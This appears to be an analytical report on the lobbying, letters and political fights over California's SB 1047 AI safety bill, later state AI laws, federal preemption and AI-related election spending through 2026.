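In the summer of 2024, companies, researchers and politicians wrote to Senator Wiener and Governor Newsom about California's SB 1047. Congress heard many of the same arguments in 2025 and 2026, this time about preemption. Many of the letters are public, but no independent source links them to Robins-Early's reporting.

### The threat to leave California

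OpenAI came out against SB 1047 a week before the Assembly vote. In a letter by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, OpenAI (2024) warned that the bill would slow innovation and lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, and Meta wrote that the bill would "deter AI innovation".

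Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, replied that companies had also predicted they would leave over California's data privacy law, but had stayed. He added that moving would not help them, because the bill's duties depended on whether a company did business in California, not where it was located.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that a developer could avoid the bill by moving out of California, because the text did not require a developer to have any link with the state and courts presume that a state's laws stop at its borders. This is a fair criticism of the drafting, but a company that offers a model to Californians is acting in California wherever its offices are, so a court would probably have applied the bill to it. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the firm's claim, in the same letter, that the bill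 unlawfully burdened interstate commerce. If companies could escape the bill by moving to Texas, it would have burdened companies in Texas very little.

The firm cited Tesla and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which had both moved their headquarters to Texas, as evidence that companies do leave. (It called the second company "HP", which is the name of a separate company.) Both moves came before the bill, and the newspaper headline the firm cites for Hewlett Packard Enterprise gives costs and recruitment as the reasons. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Silicon Valley Democrat, gave a better example in a letter that House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published. She wrote that Meta had just decided not to release some advanced models in Europe because of the rules there. That shows a company can withhold a product from a large market, although Meta didn't close its European offices.

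SB 1047 never took effect, so nobody can test OpenAI's prediction directly. The closest substitute is SB 53, in force since January 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco, and there is no good evidence that other developers have left because of the law. This is some evidence that making developers publish safety plans does not drive them out. But SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and requires much less of companies than SB 1047 would have. It therefore provides little evidence of how developers would have responded to SB 1047's ban on risky releases. Nor can anyone count the start-ups that founders decided to open elsewhere.

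### Start-ups and open models

Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in nearly 100 AI developers, argued that the bill would also apply to start-ups. It wrote that even early-stage companies "routinely" spent more than $100 million on training. It expected the number of covered models to at least triple within a year, because the computing used in training was growing about fourfold annually. The firm compared the bill's thresholds to 1990s export controls on "supercomputers" that would now apply to smartphones.

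The evidence for the first claim was weak. The firm cited how much start-ups had raised from investors, but the bill counted only the cost of the computing used to train a single model. The smartphone comparison is also flawed, because a newly trained model had to exceed both a computing and a cost threshold to be covered. As computing gets cheaper, 10^26 operations will eventually cost less than $100 million, and the bill would then have stopped covering models of that size.

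The firm was right about fine-tuning, because the version of the bill it read covered anyone who fine-tuned a large model with enough computing power, whatever they spent. The August amendments added the $10 million threshold. They also removed the perjury penalty, which had led the start-up incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 founders to warn that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Wiener disputed that reading because perjury means lying, not failing to predict something.

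The amendments did less for open models. Meta, which had released its Llama models for anyone to download, argued that developers would stop releasing models this way if the law held them responsible for how other people used them. In KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng said that fewer open models would also make it harder for outside researchers to find safety problems. Some organisations that shared the bill's aims were also worried. In *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024), Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, said the bill's drafters had overlooked models trained by public bodies and groups of researchers.

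Lofgren particularly objected to the shutdown requirement because she thought no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off. Wiener answered that the requirement covered only copies in the developer's possession. That answers her objection for downloaded models, and businesses that rent access to a model already run the risk that its developer will switch it off. Meta's point about liability is harder to answer, because the final bill made developers partly responsible for modified versions of their models. It is unknown whether Meta would have stopped releasing models.

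Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if SB 1047 passed, open models from overseas, probably China, would overtake American ones within a year. Although the bill was vetoed, the best open models are now Chinese. Stoica could still be right that the bill would have made this happen sooner.

### Anthropic and Musk

Anthropic became more favourable to the bill as lawmakers amended it. In June 2024 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that this kind of regulation was premature, and the company wrote in its first letter on the bill that it did "not support SB 1047 in its current form". In a second letter, dated the same day as OpenAI's, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was "not certain of this".

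Amodei thought companies like Anthropic could manage the bill's burden. He valued the disclosure rules most, because nothing then stopped a company from making misleading statements about its safety tests. He still worried that the attorney general could ask for court orders before harm had happened, and that the rules for auditors were ambiguous. He also blamed the bill's supporters for realising too late how much opposition needless burdens would create.

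What the bill would have cost each company explains little of this split. Anthropic said that it, OpenAI and Google had all adopted safety policies resembling those the bill required. The law would have held their less careful competitors to something similar, which gave all three a commercial reason to like it. OpenAI objected mainly to a state making the rules. Anthropic agreed that the federal government might be the better regulator in theory, but doubted that Congress would act in time.

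Elon Musk called it "a tough call" and wrote that California "should probably pass" the bill. Its rules could have bound his own company xAI, which builds large models, though they would also have bound OpenAI, with which he was feuding. xAI later sued Colorado and Minnesota, but this doesn't necessarily contradict his support for the bill, since those states' laws dealt with discrimination and fake nude images. Not all AI workers sided with their employers. Dozens of current and former staff of leading AI companies joined the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton in urging Newsom to sign, according to Michigan Public's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes AI safety bill that divided Silicon Valley*.

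### The patchwork

Kwon argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, and that states would compete with Washington for the few people who understand them. OpenAI said a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation, while federal rules would let the United States lead in setting global standards. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He slightly exaggerated, since Kwon objected to giving enforcement to the state's attorney general and a new state board, though not to the safety duties themselves.

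A year later, while the legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI (2025) complained to Newsom about some 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures. It proposed that California treat developers as compliant if they had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the European Union's code of practice. Anthropic (2025) also preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state rules, but endorsed SB 53 because AI advances "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

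Bill counts overstate the number of state AI rules, because most bills fail. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures that states adopted in 2025, and many of those concerned deepfakes or the government's own use of AI, not the development of models. States adopted more in 2026, including California's auditing laws, Minnesota's nudification ban and Colorado's replacement law. Opponents of state regulation were right that state rules would multiply, though there is no final count for 2026 yet.

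How much this costs a company depends on whether the laws conflict or only differ in strictness. New York's RAISE Act, a frontier safety law signed in December 2025, requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. A developer can obey both by reporting within 72 hours. Illinois legislators largely copied SB 53, which also makes compliance easier. The patchwork is probably a bigger burden for a company that sells hiring software in 30 states, each with its own definitions and notice requirements. Kwon's letter included no estimate of these costs.

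The argument also supports a federal standard much better than it supports the 2025 moratorium, which did not include one. OpenAI asked for "a clear federal framework". But agreeing on one is difficult. Roll Call reported that a safety group thought the bipartisan federal draft of June 2026 did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

### Why advocates would not wait for Congress

By 2024 the leading AI companies had promised the White House and several foreign governments that they would test their models for dangerous capabilities. The bill's supporters worried that nobody could enforce these promises, though they didn't doubt that the companies meant them. Senator Scott Wiener told legislators that "we don't know who will run these companies in a year or five years", or what pressure for profit they would face. Hinton wanted "legislation with real teeth", according to *Senator Wiener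 Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Wiener's office. Yoshua Bengio, who along with Hinton is one of the field's two most cited researchers, wrote an article supporting the bill.

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth organisation Encode Justice. Nathan Calvin of the Action Fund called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble". Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI and accused it of recklessness, believed that the bill would have prevented, or led an employee to report, a 2022 incident in which Microsoft gave users in India an OpenAI model without the required approval. The bill's rules on release probably would not have prevented it, because models of that time used far fewer than 10^26 operations. The incident is better evidence that companies sometimes break their own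 safety procedures.

Lofgren replied that the science was too young. Nobody had standard tests for whether a model could cause a critical harm, so she thought the legislature was asking companies to meet standards that did not exist. Wiener pointed to draft federal guidance and answered that lawmakers who wait for complete clarity will never pass anything. Lofgren had a point, since California still had no agreed way to audit AI companies two years later, when SB 1047's audit requirement would already have applied. But so did Wiener, because a company can run and publish imperfect tests without waiting for a standard, and several already did.

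The advocates were right about Congress. When Newsom vetoed the bill, Lofgren commended him and said that "Congress and the Administration are both moving on AI governance" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*). Less than four months later, Trump revoked Biden's order. Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety and also advised xAI, had warned in 2024 that a future administration could do this. Kwon's letter had cited three federal bills that OpenAI supported: the Future of AI Innovation Act, the CREATE AI Act and the National Science Foundation AI Education Act. None passed before that Congress ended. By September 2026 lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI development, but McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, cautioned that regulation might not come quickly.

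None of this shows that SB 1047 would have prevented a disaster. Anthropic thought serious misuse was possible within one to three years of August 2024, and that period has not ended.

### Present harms

Some critics wanted more regulation, but of different things. Alex Hanna, head of research at the nonprofit Distributed AI Research, thought lawmakers had focused on existential risk at the expense of discrimination. KQED reported that she wanted them to consider banning facial recognition in criminal investigations instead, where it had already led to racial discrimination. Lofgren similarly complained that SB 1047 failed to address harms such as misinformation, deepfakes and lost jobs.

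Wiener rejected the word "existential". He said the bill was about new pathogens and attacks on power grids, and that California addresses different problems in separate bills. The legislature had started the session with more than 50 AI bills, and about 30 were still pending in August.

The failure of one of them, AB 2930, suggests that SB 1047 was not the main obstacle to rules on discrimination. AB 2930 would have made discriminatory AI illegal in areas such as housing and health care, with fines of $25,000 per violation. A Senate committee narrowed it to employment, and its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, withdrew it. Nearly 100 companies from many industries had opposed it, and Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had lobbied against it. Yet Kwon's letter that August named "potential bias in hiring" as a suitable subject for state law. OpenAI may have objected only to the details of AB 2930,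 but its lobbying makes Kwon's suggestion less convincing.

### Splits within the parties

SB 1047 divided Democrats. A Democrat wrote it, a Democratic legislature passed it and a Democratic governor vetoed it. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it "well-intentioned" but "ill-informed". Lofgren, Ro Khanna and six other California Democrats in Congress had urged Newsom to veto it if it passed. Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley, said he had been pushing for "thoughtful regulation" to protect workers, according to Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps*. The Assembly Appropriations Committee, however, split along party lines, KQED reported.

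All three represented districts with many technology workers and companies, which is a reason both to listen to them about the industry and to be cautious. Pelosi was also suspected of an electoral motive, because Wiener might run against her daughter for her seat. She denied it, and nothing in the public record settles the matter. Her arguments were much the same as Lofgren's.

The moratorium divided Republicans. Ted Cruz argued that state rules would slow American companies in their race with China, and compared the proposal to a 1998 law that stopped states from taxing internet access. The comparison is loose because the 1998 law blocked one kind of tax and left states free to regulate online business in other ways. Marsha Blackburn eventually opposed the moratorium, saying Congress should not block state protections for children and artists until it had passed its own. Her state, Tennessee,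 already had a law against using AI to imitate musicians' voices.

Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against the moratorium in May 2025, and 17 Republican governors followed in June. They had an interest too, since the moratorium would have taken power away from them. The disagreement lasted into 2026, when the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. Fiefia campaigned against the AI industry's political spending, and Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that he won his state Senate contest in June.

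### Election money

The companies also paid to influence who would write the laws. Leading the Future, a network of political committees launched in August 2025, supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). An affiliated nonprofit does not have to name its donors, according to Citation Needed.

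The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has received large sums from Anthropic. WYSU (2026) reported that Anthropic announced a $20 million contribution to a related nonprofit in February, but Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, noted that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. Amodei personally gave the network $1 million. People with large stakes in AI companies therefore finance both sides, but their arguments still have to be judged on the evidence.

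Both networks backed candidates from both parties. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, found that groups favouring the industry had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats by late October. The largest fight was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry gained little on policy.

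The November results were also poor for Leading the Future. Its affiliates spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. But most Republicans whom Public First backed also lost, in a year when Democrats won Congress. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger about data centres with helping the Democrats. The results are weak evidence of what the public thinks about preemption, because voters can dislike a data centre near their homes without having a view on whether California or Congress should regulate AI models.
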